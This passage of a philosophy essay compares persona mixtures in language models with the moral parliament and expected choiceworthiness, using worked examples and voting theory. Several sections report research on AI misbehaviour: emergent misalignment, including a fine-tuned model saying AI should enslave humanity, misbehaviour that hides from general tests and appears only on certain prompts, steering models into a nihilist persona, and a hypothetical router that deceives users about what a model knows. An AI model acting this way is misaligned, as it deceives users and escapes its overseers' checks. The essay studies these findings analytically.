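The training answers refused and gave reasons in the vocabulary of a moral theory, so a model could learn that vocabulary and recognise it in the test. The judge also sometimes counted a reply as agreement when its reasons came from a different outlook. The subordinate model trained on harassment agreed with 79% of the deontological statements, but when asked whether certain duties must always be upheld, it answered yes on the grounds that its role was to carry out the duties its users had assigned to it.

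The main limitation for the comparison with a parliament is that Del Pinal and colleagues trained each character into a separate model, so no model had to draw one of the four. For the moral test they also used greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most likely word, so repeating a question would have produced the same answer. The experiment therefore shows that a model can take on an ethical character and apply it to cases outside its training, but it can't show that an ordinary model contains all four characters and alternates between them. The 63% and 61% in the first row are the shares of different statements that one model accepted when it answered each statement once, so they don't measure persona weights.

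Del Pinal and colleagues discuss, but did not test, a model trained on more than one ethical theory. A developer might train a single model on deontological answers about misinformation and virtue-based answers about cybercrime, because each kind of answer did best in its area. It is hard to predict how that model would respond to a request about bullying. They worry about an "ethical Frankenstein" with several half-formed characters, any of which might determine its response in an unfamiliar situation. They add that models trained on the judgments of many different people may already be like this.

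### A weight is not a credence

A theory's share of seats in the moral parliament reflects how likely the agent thinks the theory is to be true, while a persona's weight reflects how likely it is, given the text so far, that this character is speaking. The two are easy to confuse because both are expressed as probabilities that add up to 1 across the candidates.

Andreas's encyclopedia is a simple example of the difference. His network wrote like an A author about a third of the time because a third of the authors in its training data believed A. If twice as many authors had believed A, the network would have written like an A author more often, whether or not A was true.

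Now suppose that the doctor's model starts with equal weights on the duty-minded and the consequence-minded character. She could write that she "agreed to keep it quiet". Instead she writes that she "gave her my word", and suppose that this turn of phrase is four times likelier in conversations where the duty-minded character is speaking. By the rule that Bigelow and colleagues use, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio:

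(50 ÷ 50) × 4 = 4, or 80% to 20%.

A second phrase of the same kind would raise the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%. The patient, the secret and the danger to the third person have not changed, and the doctor has given no moral argument. So if she had been consulting a parliament with 50 seats on each side, the split would stay the same.

A person's moral confidence can also shift when someone describes the same case in warmer words, and nobody concludes from this that people have no credences. But a person who learns that the wording swayed her has reason to correct herself, since wording has no bearing on which moral theory is true. The shift to 80% needs no such correction as a prediction of who is speaking, because people who talk about giving their word turn up more often in certain kinds of conversation, and a model that ignored this would predict text less accurately.

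Bigelow and colleagues also moved the weights without using any words. In a technique called activation steering, they added a vector (a list of numbers that points towards a persona) to the model's internal state. Their fitted rule for the logarithm of the odds is

log odds = *a* × *m* + *b* + *γ* × *N*^(1 − *α*),

where *m* is the size of the added vector, *N* is the number of examples in the context, and *a*, *b*, *γ* and *α* are the four fitted numbers. The constant *b* stands for the odds before anyone intervenes. Steering and examples simply add up, so a slightly larger vector can make up for missing examples. Near the tipping point, a small change in either one can switch the model from its usual character to a moral nihilist. Very large vectors break the pattern, and steering had no clear effect on some other models. Where it works, though, it raises the weight of an outlook as directly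 as a dial raises the volume, and nobody has offered a reason to believe the outlook.

The mixture's weights do seem to carry some moral information. If most thoughtful people who have written about promises think they are binding, that is perhaps a little evidence that they are, and a model trained on their writing will have absorbed it. But this makes the mixture less like the moral parliament, which represents one person's doubts, and more like an ordinary parliament, which represents a population. It would also be a poor survey of opinion, because prolific writers count for more than those who write little, and post-training then reweights everyone according to what the developer rewards.

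A developer could try to train a model until its persona weights matched her own credences. The weights would have to stay the same when a user's phrasing changed, not just match on average, so the model would have to ignore the clues about the speaker that it learned to use in pre-training.

### Characters no one would seat

The gap between weights and credences is widest in emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The training examples had nothing to do with ethics. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能*, a Japanese-language summary of the study, the retrained model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical reflections, it sometimes replied that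 artificial intelligence should enslave humanity. Other models and training material give similar results. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would slip security holes into a user's code. A competent, well-meaning assistant would not, but someone malicious, subversive or sarcastic might. Each training example therefore raises the odds of such characters, who also have opinions about subjects other than code. When the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned, which fits this explanation because an obliging assistant would also have written it. Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment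 on GPT-4o that found an internal feature that strongly controls the misaligned answers. The same feature is active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters.

On this reading, one character who favours enslaving humanity, or several such characters together, held roughly a fifth of the weight on those questions. No sane person has 20% credence in that view, and her parliament would give it no seats, or at most a small fraction of one. The character's weight also came from examples of insecure code, which could not have justified that credence.

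A low measured rate does not prove that such a character has gone. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues on models that misbehave only when the prompt resembles their training material. Several remedies, such as adding harmless data or retraining on it afterwards, hid the problem from general tests but left it intact on those prompts. In terms of the formula, the weight *p*(*k* | *x*) had become negligible for most values of *x* but remained large for a few. Even a tiny weight matters in a system that holds millions of conversations. A credence would not vary with the prompt in this way, since someone who is almost certain that slavery is wrong remains almost certain when the subject changes to software.

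Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep its characters apart, as well as shifting the weights on them. They had four models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 personas, and asked each question ten times per persona on a scale from 0 to 5. After training on insecure code, the models gave more extreme answers. The share of GPT-4o's answers at 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after training on secure code. GPT-4o also became less consistent within a single role. Its ten answers spanned at least four points of the scale for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of persona and question, compared with two after training on secure code and none in the original model.

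A measure of how consistently the models repeated themselves fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code, so harmless training accounts for part of the effect. But the insecure code did more damage in all four models, and they did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge. If Costa and Vicente are right, emergent misalignment is more than a change in the weights on existing characters. The mixture formula can describe a change in those weights, *p*(*k* | *x*), as long as each character's own answers, *p*(*y* | *x*, *k*), stay the same. Once the characters themselves blur, it is less clear what the weights apply to. Philosophers who divide their credence among moral theories don't have this problem, because the content of utilitarianism stays the same however their confidence in it changes.

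### One voice, or something that picks the voice

Kang and colleagues accept the mixture formula for models fresh from pre-training but think it largely stops applying after post-training. Developers want a product to respond to the same prompt in much the same way each time and to keep one recognisable voice. As a result, according to Kang and colleagues, the speaker's personality hardly depends on context in a post-trained model, though context still affects other things, such as the speaker's goals.

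The evidence comes from seven open models, each tested before and after post-training. The models continued real conversations from five collections by writing the human user's next turn. Before post-training, the users' actual words were about as predictable to the models as the words the models generated. Afterward, the models' own words were highly predictable to them and the users' words much less so. This is good evidence that post-training narrows the range of voices. But the test covered imitation of human users, not moral verdicts, and the models were fairly small, with at most 24 billion parameters.

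Marks and colleagues also expect post-training to concentrate the weights, but the two views differ on how much weight the other characters keep. Bigelow and colleagues ran their persona tests on models that had already been through post-training, and a long enough run of examples still brought out the nihilist and the psychopath. So the single voice is a strong default that context can override. But an ordinary user's choice of words may change the odds very little. The shift from 50% to 80% in the doctor's case depended on starting from even odds. If post-training had pushed the duty-minded character down to 1%, the same phrase would have raised it only to about 4%.

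Even when a model answers as one character, that character may be undecided. Himmelreich's 53 to 47 split on the footbridge case came from a post-trained model, and it could reflect two characters with firm but opposing views or one character who is undecided. Counting verdicts cannot distinguish these possibilities, and the methods that might do so need a separate discussion.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour its personas explain, and they set out a range of views. At one end is the view, popular on the internet, that the model is a shoggoth, a tentacled monster that wears the Assistant as a mask and has inscrutable aims of its own. At the other end is the view that the model, like an operating system, runs the simulation in which the Assistant exists and has no aims itself.

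One of their experiments is a problem for the purest version of the second view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to toss a coin and set a harmless sum about dice if it lands heads, or a program for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, the model without post-training typically gave each result about half the time. The Assistant's preferences seem to have affected the outcome even though the Assistant was not speaking. Marks and colleagues think that many of the views in their range can accommodate this, for instance if the Assistant's traits leak into everything the model writes. A model may therefore not work as a fair lottery between moral outlooks.

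Marks and colleagues place what they call the router between the monster and the operating system. Post-training might build a simple mechanism that selects personas according to what has earned rewards, while each persona behaves normally once selected. In their example, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train this model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to answer as Alice in general and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The user would then be deceived, even though Alice never lies and Bob's denial is sincere.

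They report no sign that personas became a worse guide to models' behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they think this could change as post-training expands further. A router would make the comparison with a parliament much worse. If training had rewarded a model for keeping people talking, the router might give the doctor whichever moral character was most likely to hold her attention, even if none of the characters cared about that. The odds would then not depend on which theory is likely to be true or on who is likely to be speaking.

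## One decision: the draw, the bargain and expected choiceworthiness

Drawing a character might be a poor way to settle a moral question even if a model's persona weights exactly matched someone's credences. A numerical example of a single decision shows how the draw compares with MEC and with a bargain between delegates.

Suppose the doctor whose patient is a danger to a third person has 60% credence in T1, a theory concerned with consequences, and 40% in T2, a theory concerned with duty. She can warn the third person today (A), keep the secret (B), or give the patient until tomorrow to deliver the warning himself and step in only if he refuses (C). The scores are invented, and both theories use the same scale.

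| | T1 (60%) | T2 (40%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: warn today | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B: keep the secret | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| C: give the patient a day | 6.7 | 4.6 | 5.86 |
| The draw: A 60%, B 40% | 6 | 4 | 5.2 |

The draw is a random dictatorship of the two theories, weighted by her credences. It never selects C, giving the patient a day, because neither theory ranks C first.

MEC picks A, by a small margin over C. Delegates who expect the draw to decide if their talks fail would pick C, since it gives T1 6.7 instead of 6 and T2 4.6 instead of 4. The Nash formula also selects C, for certain rather than as part of a lottery, whether the fallback is the draw or each theory's worst score.

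If C scored 8 on both theories, MEC and the delegates would both choose it. The draw would still produce A or B, with an expected choiceworthiness of 5.2, compared with 8 for C. Even if C scored 9.9 on both theories, the draw would never select it. A mixture of single-minded characters has the same weakness, since none of them would choose C.

Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide to rules for moral uncertainty, separates methods that combine several outlooks from methods that select one and follow it. The draw belongs in the second group, alongside My Favourite Theory. In the guide's example, a hungry village wants to clear a forest that is the only home of an endangered monkey. The person deciding has 40% credence in a view that supports saving the forest and 30% in each of two views that support clearing it. Someone who draws one of these views will either save or clear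 the whole forest, and will never clear half.

### When MEC and the bargain disagree

MEC can favour a compromise too. Under MEC, the doctor would choose C if her credence in T1 were between about 45% and 58%. Both sides of the bargain prefer C to the draw only when that credence is between 54% and 67%. At 50%, the draw is worth 5 to T2, so T2's delegates would turn down C, which is worth only 4.6 to them. Nash bargaining, with the draw as the fallback, would then give a lottery with an 84% chance of C and a 16% chance of B, while MEC would give C for certain.

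*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) provides some evidence about which answer people prefer when the two approaches conflict. Participants chose between health proposals that affected three groups. In one scenario with equal groups, one proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $101 for two groups and by $1 for the third, and another cut it by $51 for everyone. The first has the larger sum of savings, but the second has the larger product. In scenarios with this conflict, participants strongly preferred the proposal with the larger product, which is the one a Nash bargain would select.

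This modestly supports choosing C over A. Moore and colleagues asked for the "best compromise", which may have steered people towards equal shares. Their groups also consisted of people, who lose something when a proposal leaves them out, unlike a false moral theory that an agent ignores. The experiment did not test the draw, because no proposal was a lottery.

### Why MEC never prefers a lottery

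The draw's low total in the table is no accident of the numbers. Suppose a lottery gives each option *o* with probability *q*(*o*), and suppose that every theory values a lottery at the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Then

EC(lottery) = Σ credence(*T*) × [Σ *q*(*o*) × score of *o* on *T*],

where the outer sum runs over theories and the inner one over options. Adding up in the other order gives

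EC(lottery) = Σ *q*(*o*) × EC(*o*).

So the lottery's expected choiceworthiness is an average of the options' expected choiceworthiness, and it can't be higher than the best option's, whatever the odds. The doctor's draw scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2, and the best option scores 6.

The same is true in voting. *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) compares a method that adds up voters' ratings with the Nash Lottery, which adds up the logarithms of each voter's expected rating. The plain sum is linear in the probabilities, so the first method gives one option a 100% chance unless there is a tie. The logarithm makes mixtures possible. If 60 voters rate the options as T1 does and 40 rate them as T2 does, the Nash Lottery elects C for certain. Without C on the ballot, it gives A a 60% chance and B a 40% chance.

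When options tie, MEC permits randomizing between them but gives no reason to prefer it. If the doctor had 50% credence in each theory and C were not available, A and B would both score 5, and so would any lottery between them. MEC would then permit her either to toss a coin or to choose A outright.

The proof also fails if a theory values the lottery itself. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a medicine and two patients with equal claims to it. Many people think tossing a coin is better than simply handing the dose to either patient, because the coin gives both a fair chance. A theory that includes this view will score the coin toss above the average of its outcomes. The doctor's draw would beat A for this reason only if T1 added a bonus of more than 1.33 points for using a lottery, or T2 a bonus of more than 2.

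It is hard to see where such a bonus would come from. Although a lottery might be a fair way to choose between the patient's interests and those of the person in danger, the 60 to 40 odds come from the doctor's doubts about ethics, not from the strength of either person's claim. A lottery can also score worse under a theory because it involves chance. If its score under both T1 and T2 were that of its worst possible outcome, the draw would score 0 on each.

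Bargaining rules that allow mixed choices, such as the Nash solution, are a further exception, since they don't maximize an average of scores. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the Nash solution can rank a lottery above the options in it, which violates Independence, an axiom of standard decision theory. Under Independence, swapping one option for an equally good one inside a lottery makes no difference, so a coin toss between two equally good options is no better than either. They don't consider the violation an objection in itself, because any rule that truly differs from MEC must violate at least one standard axiom.

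### A lottery alone gives no reason to compromise

Newberry and Ord count encouraging compromise as an advantage of proportional chances voting. In the doctor's parliament, with 60 seats for T1 and 40 for T2, both parties gain if everyone votes for C. But each party gains even more by voting for its own favourite while the other votes for C.

| Expected score on T1, T2 | T2's delegates vote for B | T2's delegates vote for C |
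|---|---|---|
| T1's delegates vote for A | 6, 4 | 8.68, 1.84 |
| T1's delegates vote for C | 4.02, 6.76 | 6.7, 4.6 |

Suppose T2's delegates will keep their promise to vote for C. If T1's delegates vote for A, the lottery gives A with a probability of 60% and C with a probability of 40%, so their expected score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6.7, or 8.68, compared with 6.7 if they also vote for C. If T2's delegates vote for B instead, T1's delegates still do better by voting for A, with an expected score of 6 rather than 4.02. The two parties are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each is better off voting for its favourite whatever the other does, so they end up with the draw, which is worse for both than C.

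Each delegate faces the temptation separately. One delegate controls one percentage point of the winning probability, and moving it from C to A raises T1's expected score by 0.033 however the other 99 vote. Heitzig and colleagues make the general point that when a ballot is drawn at random, voters have no incentive to name a compromise, even one that everybody ranks second.

Newberry and Ord's delegates therefore have a reason to make a deal, but they also need a way to bind one another to it. Because the parliament is imaginary, the agent can stipulate that they keep their promises, just as she stipulates that they believe in a lottery that never takes place. By contrast, a character drawn from a persona mixture has made no promise to the characters that weren't drawn.

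A voting rule can also encourage compromise without binding promises. *Some chance for consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2010) describes ten people choosing between three options. Six favour A, four favour B, and all ten think C is almost as good as their favourite. If the group falls back on majority rule when it can't agree, the six have reason to block C, because A will then win. Heitzig and Simmons instead give everyone two ballots, one for a consensus option and one for a favourite. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, it wins. Otherwise, a favourite ballot drawn at random decides.

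Under this rule, a delegate who refuses to name C can't benefit from the others naming it, because a single refusal cancels the consensus and triggers the lottery. T1's side gets 6.7 by naming C and 6 by refusing. Heitzig and Simmons also prove that voters always do best to name their true favourite on the second ballot. They assume that voters can talk beforehand but can't sign contracts. Talking matters because, if two delegates are already refusing to name C, no single delegate can make it the consensus by changing her own vote. Such failures disappear only when groups of voters can coordinate.

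A unanimity rule also gives every delegate a veto. With the scores invented earlier for Kira's dinner, the draw scores between 2.1 and 2.3 under the humans-only theory, depending on how the delegates who forbid pork break their tie between the linguine and the curry. The linguine scores 2 under that theory and the curry 1, so its delegates would veto both, and the draw would decide what Kira eats.

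Heitzig and colleagues later designed a method for partial agreements. It builds on a rule that lets voters approve as many options as they like. A ballot is then drawn at random, and the option on it with the most approvals overall wins. Suppose three factions all approve a compromise Z. If one withdraws its approval, Z still wins whenever another faction's ballot is drawn, so the faction that withdrew gets its favourite when its own ballot is drawn and Z the rest of the time. To prevent this, the method lets voters approve Z on the condition that enough others do. If one faction then withdraws, the others' approval lapses too, and the faction that withdrew gains nothing.

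In all of these schemes, the lottery only makes disagreement unattractive, and a separate rule has to link the voters' choices. A persona mixture that draws a character and outputs its answer has the lottery but no such rule.

### What can be said for drawing

Few philosophers have defended randomizing by credence as a rule for individual decisions, but there are serious arguments for it. The online essay *resolving moral uncertainty with randomization* starts from the comparisons that MEC needs, both between options within a theory and between theories.

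In the doctor's case, which option has the highest expected choiceworthiness depends on how the theories' scores are compared. If T2's scores were 10% larger, C would beat A by 6.04 to 6. If they were twice as large, B would win with 8. Rescaling T2's scores changes neither the draw nor the Nash bargain. The draw also needs less information than the bargain. It uses only each theory's top choice, so it works with theories that only rank the options, which the Nash formula can't handle.

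It still has trouble with theories that have no single top choice, either because several options tie or because the theory treats them as incomparable. There are also other ways to handle thin information. MacAskill and colleagues use MEC by default, but where expected choiceworthiness isn't well defined, they treat theories that only rank the options much like voters in an election.

More seriously, rejecting comparisons between theories does not protect the draw from the objection that it misses C. Each theory ranks C above the draw on its own scale, so even someone who believes that T1's points and T2's points have nothing in common can see that every theory she takes seriously ranks another option higher. MEC's choice of A avoids this objection because T1 ranks A first.

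**Fanaticism.** The draw also limits the influence of theories that assign enormous stakes to a choice. The firefighting robot followed a theory in which it had 1% credence. If it drew a theory instead, it would follow that one only 1% of the time, however large the stakes the theory assigned. But in those cases the robot would do whatever that theory recommended, even if the act were an atrocity according to all the other theories.

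Rules without a lottery can also resist fanaticism. Besides the median rule, Szabo and colleagues propose a trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the credence at the highest and lowest scores before averaging. If the robot trims 1% from each end, the extreme scores drop out, leaving −1 for the left-hand room and −2 for the right, so it goes left. These rules still need a common scale, so they address only one of MEC's two main difficulties. Newberry and Ord cite a result by Nick Beckstead that suggests every way of avoiding fanaticism has a drawback, because every approach to uncertainty is either reckless about tiny chances of huge gains, too timid to let huge gains outweigh small losses of probability, or inconsistent in how it ranks options from one choice to the next.

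A lottery also gives minorities some power. Heitzig and colleagues measure a faction's power as the probability of winning that it can guarantee for its chosen option. Under majority rule, this is zero for a faction with 49% of the votes and 100% for one with 51%. When a random ballot decides, it equals the faction's share of the votes. They also show that giving minorities power sometimes requires randomness. Suppose two factions share a good compromise and a third, smaller faction likes only its own option. If voters are strategic, a method without randomness can let the compromise win only by making the third faction's votes irrelevant.

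They recommend lotteries only for decisions that a group makes often and that are not momentous. This excludes major elections and presumably the decision whether to push someone off a footbridge. In an experiment where groups allocated real money, a sizable fraction of participants preferred a method that used chance to ordinary plurality voting, but those in the majority strongly favoured majority methods.

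It is also unclear why moral theories should get the protection that people deserve. A minority that always loses can complain that its members' lives go worse, but T2 has no life that could go worse. If T2 is false, giving it a 40% chance of controlling the doctor's action means a 40% chance that she acts on a mistake. The argument has more force when the weights stand for people. Rethink Priorities notes that bargaining describes a charity or a moral community more literally than it describes one person's mind, because a group really does contain agents with separate views. The same seems true of fairness. A model that serves a divided public may owe something to the 40% who think promises are binding, even if a single doctor has no such obligation to the theories she is unsure about. But a lottery is a strange way to meet that obligation when C is available, because in any one conversation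 the draw gives one side everything and the other side nothing, whereas C gives both sides something for certain.

James's choice between splitting his money and tossing a weighted coin shows the same contrast. Kaczmarek and colleagues observe that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars roughly in proportion to credence. If each theory's score rises in proportion to the money its cause receives, a 60–40 split gives T1 6 and T2 4, as the draw does, but without the risk that one cause gets nothing. MEC gives both the split and the draw 5.2, so it ranks them equally.

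### Honest raters and the training of models

A further argument for the draw comes from research on combining many people's preferences into one model. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that a random dictatorship is strategyproof, which means that nobody can get a better result by misreporting her preferences. MEC lacks this property. If T2 were a group of people who doubled all their scores, MEC would switch from A to B, the outcome they want. The draw ignores the size of the scores, which makes it insensitive to stakes but also means that exaggerating achieves nothing.

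This matters much less for one person's moral uncertainty because, as Newberry and Ord point out, the agent can stipulate that her imaginary delegates do not misrepresent their preferences. It could matter a good deal to a developer who asks the public what a model should do.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that a random dictatorship is unanimous, meaning that if everyone has identical preferences, it gives them what they want. This weak guarantee doesn't apply in the doctor's case because the two sides have different favourites, even though both prefer C to the draw. In the geometry they use, a random dictatorship between two people can reach only the points on a straight line between their ideal outcomes. An option like C, which is better for both than some of those points, lies off the line.

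Training may move a model towards the draw or away from it. In an appendix to *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) describe a language model that has only been pre-trained as implicitly a random dictatorship. This fits Andreas's toy encyclopedia, where the network wrote like each type of author about as often as that type occurred.

Post-training often uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that this method in effect implements the Borda rule, which scores an option by the number of pairwise comparisons it wins. In their example, three of five people rank blue above red and red above green, and the other two rank red above green and green above blue. Red wins seven comparisons,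 blue six and green two, so the trained model leans towards red although most people put blue first. A draw among their first choices would give blue 60% of the time and red 40%.

Suppose that 60 raters rank the doctor's options as T1 does and 40 as T2 does, and that all of them always pick the answer they prefer. Then A wins 120 comparisons, C 100 and B 80, and the training would push the model towards recommending A every time. Raising C's scores to 8 on both theories wouldn't change this, because the options would stay in the same order. Developers usually hold the model close to its pre-trained state during this training, so Maura-Rivero and colleagues expect it to end up between the original distribution and the single top-scoring answer.

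Wojtowicz and colleagues find that the same kind of training instead yields a random dictatorship in a limiting case where raters choose without randomness and each rater has the same weight on every question. The two results seem to differ mainly because of how the model uses the scores it has learned. In the Borda result it always gives the highest-scoring answer, while in the other it chooses between two answers with odds that depend on their scores, so some of the raters' disagreement remains as randomness. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that one fixed model can reproduce the average effects of a random dictatorship on everyone's welfare without drawing a dictator. So an outcome that looks like a lottery between characters doesn't prove that several characters exist.

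Maura-Rivero and colleagues favour maximal lotteries over both Borda and a random dictatorship. Under this rule, an option that would beat every other in a head-to-head majority vote wins for certain, and the choice is random only when there is no such option. For instance, if three people rank three colours so that each colour loses to one of the others by two votes to one, the rule gives each colour a one-third chance. In the doctor's case it would always choose A, since 60% of the credence puts A first. A persona mixture randomizes whenever its characters disagree, but on this view disagreement alone is no reason to randomize.

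### The cost of ignoring stakes

The draw doesn't depend on the size of the scores, and this is easiest to criticize when an option is disastrous according to one theory. Suppose breaking a confidence scores −1,000 on T2 instead of 0. A's expected choiceworthiness is then −394, and MEC switches to C. The draw still has a 60% chance of breaking the confidence today, and its own expected choiceworthiness falls to about −235.

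A bargain that uses the draw as its fallback has some of the same trouble. T2's delegates now have far more to fear from a breakdown in the talks, which weakens their position. The Nash formula now selects a lottery with about a 27% chance of A, a disaster according to T2, instead of selecting C for certain. With each theory's worst score as the fallback, the formula still selects C for certain. So a bargain can be much more sensitive to stakes than the draw, but only if the draw isn't its fallback.

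In the earlier meat-eating case, the draw and the Nash bargain give the same result, a 90% probability of eating meat.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt distinguish a sense of high stakes that needs no common scale, in which a choice matters more than usual by a theory's own standards. This gives a reply to a defender of the draw, who might object that talk of high stakes assumes such a scale. In their example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to give money to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. She is divided between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Under utilitarianism, the choice about money matters far more, and killing the one is slightly better than letting two die. Under common-sense morality, the choice about killing matters far more, and helping the homeless is slightly better than preventing extinction.

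| Scores on utilitarianism, common sense | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny lets two die and gives the money to preventing extinction, she follows each theory on the issue that matters more under that theory, and each theory's score is 9. If she draws one theory to settle both questions, or draws separately for each question, each theory's expected score is 0. Drawing is worse under both theories, so we can see that it gives a bad result without comparing one theory's scores with the other's.

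The draw has the same flaw, on a smaller scale, in the case of Kira's dinner. It gives her the pork pie 40% of the time, the linguine between 30% and 50%, and the curry between 10% and 30%. The last two are ranges because 20% of her credence is in a view that forbids pork but ranks the other two dishes equally. With the scores invented earlier, the draw's expected choiceworthiness is between about −28 and −26, compared with 0.8 for the curry, mostly because of the pie.

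Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider one more defence of randomizing. Suppose it would be best if society as a whole split its donations between two causes. If many people each toss a weighted coin and give everything to the cause it picks, the total will almost certainly end up close to the right split, so it shouldn't matter whether each person splits her own money or randomizes. They set this defence aside because it uses a rule for moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem, and they think the rule should first make sense for someone deciding alone. The draw does badly by that standard, but the standard may not suit a language model, which answers the same question for many people.

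## Repeated decisions: reversals, unequal treatment and evening out

A language model may answer the same moral question for thousands of people, and one person may ask it about many connected decisions. How a persona mixture behaves over such a series depends on how often it draws a character. It could draw once per decision or once per conversation, or a developer could draw once and give every user the same character permanently.

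Real models probably come closest to drawing one character per conversation, because the words already in a conversation tend to determine which character is speaking. A new conversation starts from the original weights, so someone who opens one for each question gets a new draw each time. A developer could approximate a lasting draw by picking a character by lottery and training the model until it almost never answered as any other.

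### A programme started and cancelled

Suppose the doctor's hospital could test leftover blood samples for a hereditary disease without asking the patients. The doctor decides in January whether to start and in June whether to continue, and nobody benefits unless the programme runs for a full year. T1, the theory concerned with consequences, favours the programme because early treatment saves lives. T2, the theory concerned with duty, opposes it because the patients haven't consented. The scores are again invented.

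| | T1 (60%) | T2 (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start and finish | 10 | 0 |
| Never start | 4 | 10 |
| Start, then cancel | 0 | 3 |

Starting and then cancelling is worse than never starting under both theories. Under T1 this is because it wastes money, and under T2 because it still tests some patients without their consent.

If the doctor asks a model each time and it makes a fresh draw for each answer, there is a 60% chance that it first draws T1's character, who tells her to start, and a 40% chance that in June it draws T2's character, who tells her to cancel. The chance that she starts and then cancels is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, whereas with a lasting draw it is zero.

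| | Finished | Never started | Cancelled | Expected score on T1, T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws | 36% | 40% | 24% | 5.2, 4.72 |
| One lasting draw | 60% | 40% | 0% | 7.6, 4 |
| Fresh draws, with each cancelled programme never started | 36% | 64% | 0% | 6.16, 6.4 |

Both theories rank the lottery in the last row above fresh draws, so the 24% is a loss with no offsetting gain. But the lasting draw scores lower on T2 than fresh draws do, because T2's character loses its second chance to stop the programme.

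More reviews make a reversal more likely. If the programme came up for review four times, fresh draws would lead her to start and then cancel it 52% of the time, and to finish it less than 8% of the time. Foresight might not prevent this. If T1's character took the June draw into account in January, it would expect a score of 6 from starting and 4 from not starting, so it would still recommend starting.

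With one draw per conversation, the doctor will probably meet the same character in June if she returns to January's conversation. If she opens a new one, the risk of a reversal is back to 24%. Suppose she pastes January's advice into the new conversation, and this raises the weight of T1's character from 60% to 95%. The risk falls to 3%, but only because the model now favours whichever character it happened to draw in January. Nobody has given an argument for T1.

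### One character for good

A lasting draw makes decisions consistent by basing them all on one theory. Before the draw, T2 has a 40% chance of being that theory. If it isn't drawn, it never determines any decision. After the draw, the model behaves much as it would under My Favourite Theory, except that the theory was chosen by lottery.

Consistency is also weak evidence of good judgment. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained to argue from five assigned ethical frameworks and rewarded for the quality of its arguments. After training, it committed to a verdict more readily, and its verdicts changed less when the material was reordered. But it also accepted the user's framing more often and became less accurate on a test that asks for the morals of fables, and a consistency check would have missed both problems.

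A case from Gustafsson shows that a lasting draw can also be worse on every theory than an available alternative. Suppose the doctor is evenly divided between T1 and T2 and is about to read an argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 60%. She will then choose between a bold option, which scores 5 on the theory the argument supports and 1 on the other, and a safe option, which scores 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, she always picks the bold option. Whichever theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will support it, so the bold option has an expected score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, compared with 4 for the safe option.

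Gustafsson doesn't discuss drawing characters, but the same calculation applies. If a character is drawn at 60 to 40 after she has read the argument, the bold option is chosen 60% of the time, and the expected score on each theory is 3.64. If a character is instead drawn beforehand at even odds and kept, the expected score is 3.7. Both scores are below 4 because neither character has any reason to play safe when the argument favours its own theory.

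Gustafsson also considers an agent who makes a plan at the start and sticks to it. He objects that she would have to ignore moral evidence she gets later, and that no single moment deserves such authority over the rest. Both objections also apply to drawing a character once and keeping it. The draw has even less authority than a plan, because the character is chosen at random.

### The parliament's own reversals

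A moral parliament that makes decisions one at a time has a related fault. Newberry and Ord illustrate it with three theories, each with a third of the credence.

| | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | best | worst | second |
| Option B | second | best | worst |
| Option C | worst | second | best |

In a vote between A and B, the delegates of T1 and T3 prefer A, so A wins with two thirds of the vote. B beats C with the same share, and C beats A. Each vote has only two options, which leaves no room for a compromise.

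Suppose the agent starts with C and, for a small fee each time, can swap it for B, then B for A, then A for C. Her parliament approves every swap. She ends up with C again after paying three fees, and on all three theories she would have done better to refuse every swap.

A persona mixture does better here. With fresh draws, each swap has a two-thirds chance of approval, so the chance of completing the cycle is 8 in 27, or about 30%. With a lasting draw, the chance is zero, because each character has a fixed ranking and stops when it reaches its favourite. MEC can't complete the cycle either, because it gives each option a single total.

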